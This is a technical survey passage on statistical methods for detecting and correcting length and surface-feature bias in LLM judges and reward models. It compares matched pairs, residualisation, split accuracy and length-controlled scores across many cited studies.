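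Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built a set of length-matched answer pairs from RewardBench 2. They took 17 questions from each of its six subsets, 102 in all. A correct and an incorrect answer could be paired only if their word counts differed by at most 20 words and at most 25%. Before collecting any verdicts, the researchers picked the eligible pairs closest in length. The median difference was 6.5 words.

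Each judge compared each pair in both orders under two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, judges had to choose the better response. Under the strict prompt, they had to declare a tie unless one response had a material advantage. Ties, wrong choices and invalid outputs all counted as failures. The lower bounds are one-sided 95% bootstrap bounds, with questions resampled within each subset.

| Judge | Prompt | Picked the labelled answer | Lower bound | Ties, of 204 verdicts |
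|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 58.8% | 53.9% | 67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 87.3% | 83.3% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 79.4% | 74.5% | 14 |

The researchers had required a lower bound of at least 75%. Both judges met this requirement with the neutral prompt but not with the strict one, where Qwen3.6-35B missed it by half a percentage point.

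The treatment of ties explains most of Qwen2.5-32B's drop. When the model picked an answer, it was right 88% of the time under the strict prompt and 83% under the neutral one. A value-over-length probe would replace each tie with the baseline's prediction, which is right about half the time on matched pairs. Counting ties as half right gives the model an accuracy of about 75% under the strict prompt and about 83% under the neutral one, which shrinks the gap from 24 points to about 7.

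Usami and colleagues also showed each judge exact duplicates of the correct answer. They call a preference between two identical texts "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. All four combinations of judge and prompt declared a tie on all 102 duplicates. Duplicates match in length and in everything else, but a judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test. The researchers therefore treat the duplicate test and the accuracy test as separate requirements.

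They later gave the same 102 pairs to two newer judges, qwen3.8-flash-next and gpt-oss-120b. These picked the labelled answer 87% to 91% of the time under either prompt, so the failure with the strict prompt did not recur. Pooled figures can hide large differences between subsets. On a further 485 pairs with the same limits on length, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B picked the labelled answer in 79.7% of its verdicts overall under the strict prompt, but in only 37.7% on the subset that tests precise instruction following. Ties count as failures here too, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge did worse than chance.

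Matching limits the size of the length difference but not its direction. The correct answer could still be a few words shorter in every pair, so the length-only baseline is worth running on matched pairs too.

Matching also discards every pair with a large difference in length, where a length bias has the most effect. Suppose the two answers are close in length in 20% of a benchmark's pairs, and length predicts nothing there. A judge is right in 80% of these pairs, but in the other pairs it picks the longer answer, as the baseline does. Its matched accuracy is 30 points above chance, while its gain over length on the whole benchmark is only 6 points. Conversely, matching understates the gain of a judge that is good at spotting padding, because much of that gain comes from pairs in which a much longer answer is the worse one, and matching removes them.

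The pairs that remain may also differ from the rest in other ways. Choosing the incorrect answer closest in length changes which mistake the judge has to notice, and questions without a close pair drop out. Usami and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to questions that have a close pair. The smaller sample also makes the estimate less precise. If a fifth of the pairs remain, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is roughly 2.2 times as large.

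### Residualisation and length balancing

The regression step in partial correlation works on any numerical signal, including a judge's activations. Residualisation means regressing surface features out of such a signal, then testing whether what remains still predicts the label.

Mukherjee and Sitaram applied it to their activation probes on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where a probe could score well just by learning that shorter answers tend to win. They trained two kinds of probe on 50 judges. The simpler kind uses what the judge's own output layer would produce if applied at each depth of the network, and the other uses a compressed version of the activations.

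| Predictor on adversarial LLMBar | Accuracy | After removing nine surface features | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler probe | 75.8% | 61.0% | 50.0% |
| Probe on the activations | 84.6% | 68.6% | 50.7% |

Removing the surface features reduced the activation probe's lead over chance by almost half. The probe still scored well above the shuffled-label score for all 50 judges.

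The 68.6% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of what the activations contain besides surface features. It could be too low because shorter answers are right about 80% of the time in this set, so an activation that tracks whether an answer addresses the request will correlate with length, and the regression removes part of that useful signal along with the length. It could be too high because a linear regression leaves any curved relationship with length in place and can't remove a feature nobody measured. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore claim only that the signal survives the controls they applied.

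A residualised signal can predict the label without improving on length alone. For example, a judge whose two-way choices were right 68.6% of the time would add no accuracy to a length rule that is right about 80% of the time.

Length balancing needs no regression. The analyst selects a subset in which the longer answer is right exactly half the time, so a rule based only on which answer is longer scores 50%. This can discard much of the data. The longer answer is right in only about 64 of the 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, so a strictly balanced subset could keep those 64 and an equal number of the others, discarding about 191 pairs. Giving the rarer kind of pair more weight avoids discarding data, but the estimate still depends heavily on those 64 pairs. Neither version controls for the size of the length difference unless the analyst balances that too.

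On a length-balanced subset of LLMBar, where length doesn't predict the better answer, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a probe on the judges' activations scored 68.4%, while the judges' order-averaged verdicts scored 48.2%, about chance. Despite the judges' low accuracy on LLMBar, their activations therefore contain some information about which answer is better that their verdicts don't reflect.

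That finding has two limits. The probe learned from human labels which activation patterns to use, while the judge had no such labels to learn from. The result also doesn't show that the judge used the information and then overrode it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can decode, activations that change the verdict when edited, and information that the judge relied on. They report evidence only for the first two.

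One of their experiments suggests that correcting a length bias doesn't supply the missing information. They found a direction in the activations that represents length and removed it while the judge was running. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but the verdicts agreed with the human labels no more often than before.

### Split accuracy

Split accuracy gives the judge's accuracy separately for when the longer answer is right and when the shorter one is. The length-bias measure used earlier is computed from these two figures, and their average is the judge's expected accuracy on a length-balanced set.

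The table applies these measures to some of the invented judges from earlier. The partial correlation again controls only for which answer is longer.

| Judge | Longer minus shorter, in points | Average of the two | Partial correlation | Gain over length, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Even-handed | 0 | 70.0% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Leaning | +37 | 78.6% | 0.65 | 16 |
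| Example A | +50 | 65.0% | 0.35 | 7.5 |
| Example B | +87 | 51.7% | 0.07 | 0 |

The even-handed judge scores higher than the judge in example A on both the balanced average and the partial correlation, but it has no gain. Both measures detect information beyond which answer is longer, even when that information is too weak to change a decision.

The two accuracies, together with the share of pairs of each kind, are enough to calculate the gain. Let s be the share of pairs in which the longer answer is right, a the judge's accuracy on those pairs and b its accuracy on the others. If s is at least one half and the judge is not consistently wrong, the gain from a two-way verdict is:

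gain = (1 − s) × b − s × (1 − a), or zero if this is negative

The first term covers the pairs where the judge correctly picks the shorter answer, and the second covers the pairs where it wrongly picks the shorter answer. Example A gives 0.35 × 0.40 − 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.075. If a study publishes all three figures, readers can therefore calculate a rough value-over-length probe from them, but not the probe's interval.

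The same split works for features other than length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tests judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The researchers suspected that these judges favour the more informative answer (the one with more explanation, context or detail) even when it contradicts the image. They had GPT-4o decide which answer was more informative without seeing the image. On 100 pairs sampled from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. They then split each judge's accuracy by whether the more informative answer was the right one.

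| Judge | Accuracy when the more informative answer is right | Accuracy when the less informative answer is right | Informativeness bias, in points | Length bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

All four judges had a larger informativeness bias than length bias, so an audit that checked only length would have missed most of the bias. The judges also ranked differently on the two biases. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the smallest length bias, but its informativeness bias was larger than Phi-4-multimodal's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may have smaller biases.

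To test whether length explained the result, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and extra words but no new information. They kept only the pairs that ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. The paper concludes that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. The experiment shows that length can't account for the whole effect, but it is weaker evidence for this causal claim. Padding also makes an answer repetitive, so a judge that penalises repetition would favour the unpadded answer. That answer is usually the more informative one, so the penalty could keep the measured bias high.

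The more informative answer was right in 68% of the pairs, so always picking it would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 66.5% overall. If informativeness replaces length in the formula above, GPT-4o's gain is zero. Removing the image from GPT-4o's input lowered its accuracy by only one point, which is also consistent with it adding little beyond informativeness.

The paper's remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into a reference text, and then compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%, about 8 points above the informativeness rule, so its verdicts now add something that informativeness doesn't provide. GPT-4o's informativeness bias was still 44.8 points, so it remains badly flawed by that measure.

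A positive gain on a value-over-length probe therefore rules out only length as the explanation. A judge that always picked the more informative answer might well beat a length-only baseline on these pairs without using the image. Adding informativeness to the baseline would reveal this, but a person or another model would first have to rate how informative the answers in each pair are.

A gap between the two accuracies also doesn't prove that length influences the judge. The pairs in which the shorter answer is right may be harder. Suppose the wrong answer in those pairs is usually a long one with a subtle factual error, while the wrong answer in the other pairs stops halfway. A judge that uses only content would do worse on the first group and appear to have a length bias. Lengthening the same answer, as Ye and colleagues did, tests the influence of length more directly.

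### Adjusted scores

Leaderboards control for length for a different reason. Some language models write longer answers than others, so leaderboards correct the judge's score for each model to make the comparison fair.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known example. For each model, it fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the judge will prefer that model's answer to the baseline model's:

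logit P(judge prefers the model's answer) = θ + φ × tanh(d / σ) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline model, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is ten times longer doesn't count ten times as much. The last term accounts for instruction difficulty, where γ is the difficulty and ψ is its effect on this model's relative strength. After fitting the regression, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline model's.

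Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline (θ = 0), difficulty has no effect, and φ is 1. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the judge prefers the model's answers 68% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

This formula resembles the joint model, but it predicts the judge's verdict rather than the label, and it uses no labels at all. If a judge preferred whichever answer contained more commas, the regression would remove the effect of length and then rank the models by their use of commas. If the judge chose at random, every model would have an adjusted win rate near 50%, and the regression would not show whether the models were equally good or the judge was useless.

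A more recent adjustment estimates the effect of length by experiment. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used gpt-oss-120b to judge answers to medical cases. The judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written by physicians, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns. An answer with a safety-critical error scores zero. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria.

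To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues gave two models a random third of the open-ended cases with three different instructions, asking for a concise, an ordinary or a detailed interpretation. They fitted a line to the average score and length under the three instructions, separately for each model and each of two kinds of case. The four slopes ranged from 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters, with an average of 0.058. The adjusted score of each answer is:

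adjusted score = score − 0.0000575 × (length − reference length)

The reference length is the median for that kind of case, 1,151 characters for cases that state the clinical question and 1,730 for cases built from real laboratory reports. If a 2,151-character answer to the first kind of case scored 0.50, its score would drop to about 0.44. Scores can't fall below zero, and answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero.

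The adjustment left the ranking of ten models unchanged on the laboratory cases. On the other cases, the rankings before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's score fell from 0.453 to 0.407, and it lost second place to Kimi-K3, whose score rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

Models that write longer answers may also be better, and changing the instruction instead of comparing different models avoids this problem. But an instruction to be detailed changes both the content of an answer and its length, so the slope mixes the two effects, and subtracting all of it may penalise useful content. The slope also comes from two models but is applied to ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length.

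An adjusted score measures a model and the gain over length measures a judge, so the two can't strictly contradict each other. A leaderboard needs an adjustment if its judge has a length bias, whether or not that judge is informative.

To test the judge, Zhao and colleagues had three physicians independently decide whether answers to 159 laboratory cases met a total of 1,296 criteria. The judge matched the physicians' majority vote on 94.5% of the criteria. A value-over-length probe could use the same decisions, with a baseline that uses an answer's length to predict whether it meets a criterion. Most criteria were not met, so the baseline's accuracy would start well above 50%. The folds and the bootstrap would need to keep all the criteria for a case together.

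### The methods side by side

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over length | Does the verdict improve predictions of the label once length is known? | Accuracy can miss information that is too weak to change a choice |
| Partial correlation | Do scores and labels still agree after removing a linear effect of length? | Misses curved effects of length |
| Matched pairs | How accurate is the judge when both answers are about equally long? | Discards the pairs where length bias matters most |
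| Residualisation | Does a signal still predict the label without its link to surface features? | Removes real information that varies with length |
| Length balancing | How accurate is the judge when longer and shorter answers win equally often? | Leaves few pairs when length is a strong predictor |
| Split accuracy | Does accuracy depend on whether the longer answer is right? | Confuses length bias with a difference in difficulty |
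| Adjusted scores | How would a model score if its answers were of standard length? | Doesn't test whether the judge is informative |

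## When length is part of quality, and when labels share the bias

The methods above remove the effect of length, or at least account for it first. That makes sense if length has nothing to do with quality, but a complete answer usually takes more words than an incomplete one. People may also reward length for its own sake, which would bias the labels toward longer answers. A judge's gain over length can be the same in all of these cases, so interpreting it requires some idea of why length predicts the label.

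### Three reasons why length can predict a label

In these diagrams, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

- Length as a nuisance: writer → length, and writer → quality → label. A stronger model happens to write longer answers, so length predicts the label without making any answer better.
- Length as a result of completeness: completeness → length, and completeness → quality → label. Covering more of the question takes more words and also improves the answer.
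- Length as a cause of the label: length → label. Annotators choose the longer answer because it is longer.

Length can be part of quality at the same time as labels share the bias toward length. If extra detail makes an answer longer and annotators reward the length, completeness affects the label partly through length, which statisticians call a mediator. Controlling for length then removes that part of completeness's effect, rather than only the irrelevant variation it would remove if length were a nuisance variable.

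In example A, length alone scored 65% and the judge gained 7.5 points. If length was a nuisance, the 65% depends on which models wrote the answers. On new pairs where the longer answer was better only half the time, a judge with the same two split accuracies would score 65% against a baseline of 50%, a gain of 15 points. The 7.5-point gain therefore understates what the judge could add elsewhere.

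If longer answers won because they were more complete, the baseline is also correct on pairs where the judge identified the more complete answer. The 7.5 points then measure what the judge adds to a word count, which may be much less than its ability to assess answers. If annotators simply liked long answers, the judge improves on the baseline only where they preferred the shorter one.

Lengths, verdicts and labels aren't enough to tell these three cases apart, because each case could produce the same table of 1,000 pairs. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes length and content separately, or labels from another source.

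### A judge that rewards completeness

Suppose the more complete answer is always better, and that it is also longer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. A judge identifies the more complete answer 88% of the time, whatever the lengths. Always picking the longer answer is right 90% of the time, so the judge's two-way verdict gains nothing over length. On pairs of equal length, however, the judge would still score 38 points above chance. Subtracting length removes most of the evidence that the judge can do its job, a problem known as over-correction.

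People can fail the probe in the same way. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of collecting expert judgments, using outputs at several intended levels of quality. The longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared, but people preferred the higher-quality output only 66.9% of the time. Their choices would therefore show no gain over length, although this does not prove that they ignored content.

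The researchers later produced longer versions of the weaker outputs and collected 300 new judgments from 12 of the original annotators. They caution that the new judgments still don't separate length bias from quality, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

Over-correction also affects reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two ways of removing the influence of length from reward models both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *CoLD* (2025), which studies models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, found that a plain length penalty shortened solutions without making more of them correct and could reduce accuracy, probably because it removed useful steps along with redundant ones.

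*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should make no difference to a reward model's score when correctness is held fixed. This is a better target than complete neutrality about length. A model may still favour longer answers overall, as long as extra words don't lead it to prefer a wrong answer.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of constructed pairs to separate filler from completeness. In 50 expansion pairs, a model lengthened an answer without adding facts. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut full answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length. The expansion column below gives the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one.

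| Judge | Expansion: net preference for longer, in points | Truncation: chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | 100% |

On the truncation pairs alone, all five judges look much like the always-longer rule. The expansion pairs show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favour complete answers but not filler, while the other three favour both. Some of the supposed expansions came out shorter than the originals, which makes the expansion result less clean. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

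### Longer answers, equal averages

A length effect can appear strong or absent in the same set of grades, depending on which answers are compared. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. These six configurations then graded all the answers. For most questions they had a rubric, meaning the official answer, published scoring criteria, or both.

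Within a question, longer answers scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against 230), and the two models' mean scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks). At high effort, Luna's shorter answers outscored Sonnet's by 0.055.

Lin explains this as aggregation reversal (Simpson's paradox), in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Among answers to the same question, those that meet more of the criteria are both longer and better. Between models, length mostly reflects writing style, so a model doesn't score higher for having a longer style.

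In an invented example, two writers each produce three answers to a question worth ten points. The terse writer uses 29 characters for each point covered, and the wordy writer uses 65.

| Points covered | Score | Terse writer's length | Wordy writer's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 174 | 390 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 232 | 520 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 290 | 650 |

Both writers average 0.8, although one writes more than twice as much. Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is still +0.48. Lin's correlations are higher, possibly because rank correlations ignore the size of score differences, which affects means. For example, a wordier model could win narrowly on most questions and lose badly on a few.

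The example also shows how much the result of a value-over-length probe depends on how answers are paired. If both answers in each pair come from the same writer, the longer one is always better. Picking the longer answer then scores 100%, and even a perfect judge can't improve on that. If each pair contains one answer from each writer and ties are excluded, the wordy writer's answer is always longer but better only half the time. A perfect judge then beats the always-longer rule by 50 percentage points. A binned length baseline could close that gap in such a regular example, because the wordy writer's answer is better only when it is more than twice as long.

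Lin's equal means are good evidence against a large reward for length, but they don't rule out a small one. The means could also be equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them a small bonus for length. The study can't check this because no human examiners graded the answers. The comparison also covers only two model families.

The finding may also depend on the judges having the official answer. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answer for 12 questions, the judges agreed less and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. A judge without this guidance has to work out what a complete answer contains, and may treat length differently.

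### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favour long answers mainly because of the information in them. They assume that an answer's quality, as reflected in its win rate, has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity but, by definition, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which rises with word count.

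They tested each part by having GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under different prompts. GPT-4 also judged the results against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. The first experiment varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers made deliberately biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail won far less than half the time, while answers written to be logical won more than half. Repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate, so the judge did not reward length alone.

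The second experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Another prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic. Human evaluators compared the same kinds of answers, and Hu and colleagues also calculated AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

| Answers requested | Human win rate | GPT-4 win rate | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
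| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The result for repeated text is the most persuasive, because it separates length from information. The rest of the argument is weaker. The experiments show that changes in desirability and in information both affect win rates, but not that quality is only the sum of the two. Desirability is close to a restatement of what a win rate measures. Hu and colleagues also count unrelated detail as a loss of desirability, so the theory can explain one long answer's success by its information and another's failure by its undesirability. GPT-4 wrote both answers in each comparison and judged them. A prompt for more detail may also change accuracy and organisation as well as the amount of information.

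Hu and colleagues conclude from the table that length control is unreliable, since its result for concise answers is 24 points above the human one. But the length-controlled figure estimates the result for answers of equal length, while the human evaluators compared the answers at their actual lengths. Length control over-corrected if people preferred the detailed answers for their content, but it removed a real bias if they preferred them for their length. Agreement with human preferences can't show which happened, because we don't know whether those preferences reflect content or length.

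The researchers' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word range. The human win rate for concise answers rose to 29.6%, and GPT-4's was within about one percentage point. Two answers under 200 words can still differ severalfold in length, so length may still have some effect.

### When labels favour length

If annotators favour long answers, the probe can penalise a judge for choosing the correct answer. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one is longer in 500. Annotators identify the correct answer in half of the pairs where it is longer and half of those where it is shorter. In the rest, they can't tell which answer is correct, so they choose the longer one.

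The annotators then label the longer answer as better in 750 pairs, so length alone scores 75% against their labels. Suppose one judge always picks the correct answer on these pairs, and another always makes the same choice as the annotators.

| Judge | Matches annotators | Gain over length, annotators' labels | Picks the correct answer | Gain over length, correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
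| Always correct | 75% | 0 points | 100% | 50 points |
| Same choices as annotators | 100% | 25 points | 75% | 25 points |

When the judges are scored against the annotators' labels, the perfect judge appears to add nothing and the flawed one looks excellent. The ranking reverses when the labels record correctness. Log loss would show that the perfect judge's verdicts contain some information about the annotators' labels, but it would still rank the flawed judge first.

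PRIMEAPE's measure of length bias has the same weakness, because it subtracts the human preference for longer responses from the judge's. A judge less influenced by length than people are would appear biased toward short answers.

How strongly people favour length varies between datasets. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI responses with how they rate them, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature studied. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. The association was stronger for longer prompts and controversial topics. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length between chosen and rejected responses.

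*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* shows this variation within a single field, scientific question answering. Its regressions estimate how much a one-standard-deviation advantage in length changes a response's chance of winning, holding several citation features and the amount of unique content fixed. In 12,249 SciArena comparisons from 102 researchers, the estimate was −1.2 percentage points and not significant. In 169 ResearchQA comparisons, it was +21.4 points.

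The judges' length preferences don't match the human ones. On ResearchQA, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer responses by 5.9 to 11.2 points, about half the human figure or less. Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer responses on SciArena, where people showed no clear preference. These two judges therefore appear to overvalue length when compared with the SciArena labels, but not when compared with the ResearchQA labels.

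Even the 21.4 points may not be an effect of length. Every ResearchQA comparison is between the same two models, so if one usually writes longer answers and people prefer that model for other reasons, some of that preference will look like an effect of length. The researchers present their estimates as correlations, and suggest that differences in annotators, procedures and responses may explain the contrast with SciArena.

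Some annotators probably use length as a shortcut. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that its users may vote without reading both responses carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality or thoroughness. Annotators who do this believe they are rewarding completeness, so asking them for their reasons won't necessarily reveal the bias.

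Testing a judge against preference labels can be seriously misleading when preference is a poor guide to what matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that the preferred responses were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of a rubric, for both short and long case descriptions. A judge that picked out the safer answers would tend to score badly against those preferences, with or without a control for length.

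Labels based on verified correctness avoid this problem, because an annotator's preferences can't change which answer is right. Length may still predict correctness for other reasons. *One Bias After Another* sampled correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and the incorrect ones averaged 183.9 words, compared with 171.1 for the correct ones. That difference comes from how the model produced its answers, so a length-only baseline is necessary with these labels too.

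Correctness labels exist only for questions with checkable answers, and they don't measure clarity or helpfulness. If the same pairs have both correctness and preference labels, running the probe on each set shows how much the conclusion depends on the labels. A judge that adds much more information beyond length when predicting correctness than when predicting preference may be less affected by a bias that the annotators have, but it may also miss qualities they value.

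### Formatting and repetition

A positive gain over length can come from some other surface feature. Suppose only one answer in each pair uses markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and annotators prefer that answer 65% of the time. If length predicts their preferences no better than chance, a judge that always picks the formatted answer will gain 15 points over length without assessing the content of either answer.

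Some judges come close to that rule. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content in markdown and in plain prose, then asked two people and five judges to choose between the versions on 30 pairs. The people chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Most of Llama's other verdicts were ties, so it chose markdown about 96% of the time when it picked a side.

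The human comparison is small. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik gives the human figure a margin of about plus or minus 13 points, so the gap is clear for both Gemini models but less so for Llama. In the full set of pairs, the judges' preference for markdown was generally stronger on technical questions than on creative writing, so some of that preference may reflect a real advantage in readability. People reward formatting too. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, each standard deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more rating points.

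Repetition, by contrast, makes an answer longer but less appealing. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) studied "echo", in which a model continues after its final answer by repeating phrases or the whole question and answer. They added echo to answers in 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. Adding echo to the first answer reduced its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, while adding it to the second raised the first answer's chance to 81%.

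The effect was much smaller when only one answer was correct. In those pairs, the first answer's chance of winning was 7 percentage points lower with echo in the first answer than with echo in the second, compared with 52 points in the main result. The interval for the smaller effect runs from a 21-point drop to a 6-point rise, so a moderate effect remains possible. Still, o3 seems to have relied mostly on correctness when only one answer was correct, and on echo otherwise.

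A probe that uses correctness labels needs pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where echo had little influence on the verdict. Preference labels also cover pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, and these made up almost 58% of the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected. If human annotators dislike echo too, a judge could show a gain on such pairs just by detecting repetition, which length alone can't capture because some answers are long for good reasons.

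Remeli and Hardt also found that correcting for length, headings, bold text, lists and a judge's bias toward its own model family barely changed their rankings of models. That is reassuring for leaderboards, but a bias can often decide individual pairs and still have little effect on a ranking, because the ranking averages over thousands of verdicts.

### Widening the baseline

The remedy is to give both predictors the other surface features as well. Each feature enters as the difference between answer A and answer B, so swapping the answers still reverses the prediction. With h for headings, l for list items and r for repeated text, the joint model becomes:

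logit P(label favours A) = b·x + d₁·h + d₂·l + d₃·r + c·v

The baseline is the same formula without c·v, fitted separately. The difference in accuracy now measures the judge's gain over surface features. In the markdown example, the judge's 15-point gain falls to zero, because the baseline can learn the same rule from the labels. A measure of repetition can be as simple as the share of five-word sequences that appear more than once. Each extra coefficient makes overfitting more likely, so a few features chosen in advance are better than a long list.

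Adding features that reflect content brings back the problem of over-correction. In a small example from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, seven text-based proxies for qualities in the paper's survey, including relevance, raised the explained variance in ratings from 19.5% to 22.6%, a gain of 3.1 percentage points. When the regression already included length, formatting and the other features outside the survey, the same proxies raised it from 23.1% to 25.6%, a gain of 2.5 points. About a fifth of the proxies' contribution therefore overlapped with those surface features, and the regression can't show which set of features explains the overlap.

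The overlap grows as features come closer to measuring the answer's quality. A count of the question's key terms is still easy to compute, but it partly measures whether the answer is on topic. A rating of informativeness, the feature that *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found judges to favour, mostly assesses content. If the baseline includes another good judge's scores, the gain measures only what the tested judge adds to the other. That helps someone decide whether to use both, but a gain of zero would no longer suggest that the tested judge relies on surface features.

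The target from *One Bias After Another* helps decide which borderline features belong in the baseline. If two answers are equally correct and complete, padding or markdown shouldn't decide between them, so those features belong in it. The number of criteria met should be left out because the judge is supposed to detect it. It also helps to report the gain over length first and then the gain over the wider baseline. If the gain falls from 12 points to 2, formatting or repetition can account for most of the original gain, but the fall doesn't show that the judge used them.

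### When evaluators favour shorter text

Most of these examples involve a preference for longer answers, but machine translation has the opposite problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it to a reference version. They took professional translations in ten languages, which they considered error-free, and extended each passage from one segment (one or two sentences) to five. As the passages grew, scores fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the metric and language. The researchers argue that the drops were too large to be explained by longer passages having more room for small errors.

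They also compared shorter and longer translations of the same text that two bilingual raters judged equal in quality. Averaged across languages, two trained metrics scored the shorter version higher 50.4% to 60.4% of the time, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. The rates varied widely between languages. For translation into English, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher 75.7% of the time when the source was Japanese, while MetricX-24 did so 44.0% of the time when the source was Chinese.

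Zhang and colleagues traced the bias in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. The metric had learned to associate length with mistakes. Using larger versions of the model did not reliably reduce the bias, but training on errors per unit of length reduced it substantially.

Human translation scores can also be biased by length. The usual scheme subtracts points for every error, so a long translation with a few minor errors can score below a shorter, worse one. A length-only baseline fitted to such scores would favour shorter translations, and a metric that only penalised length would agree with the scores fairly often.

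Short answers can also be better in mathematical reasoning. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trains language models with a learned scorer, long responses were less often correct in the data used to fit the scorer. The model's responses became 35% shorter during training when the researchers left this length dependence in the reward, and 34% longer when they fully corrected for it.

These patterns are another reason to estimate the direction of the length effect from the labels instead of assuming that longer text wins. In translation, that direction may differ between languages, so the baseline and the joint model may both need a separate length coefficient for each language pair.
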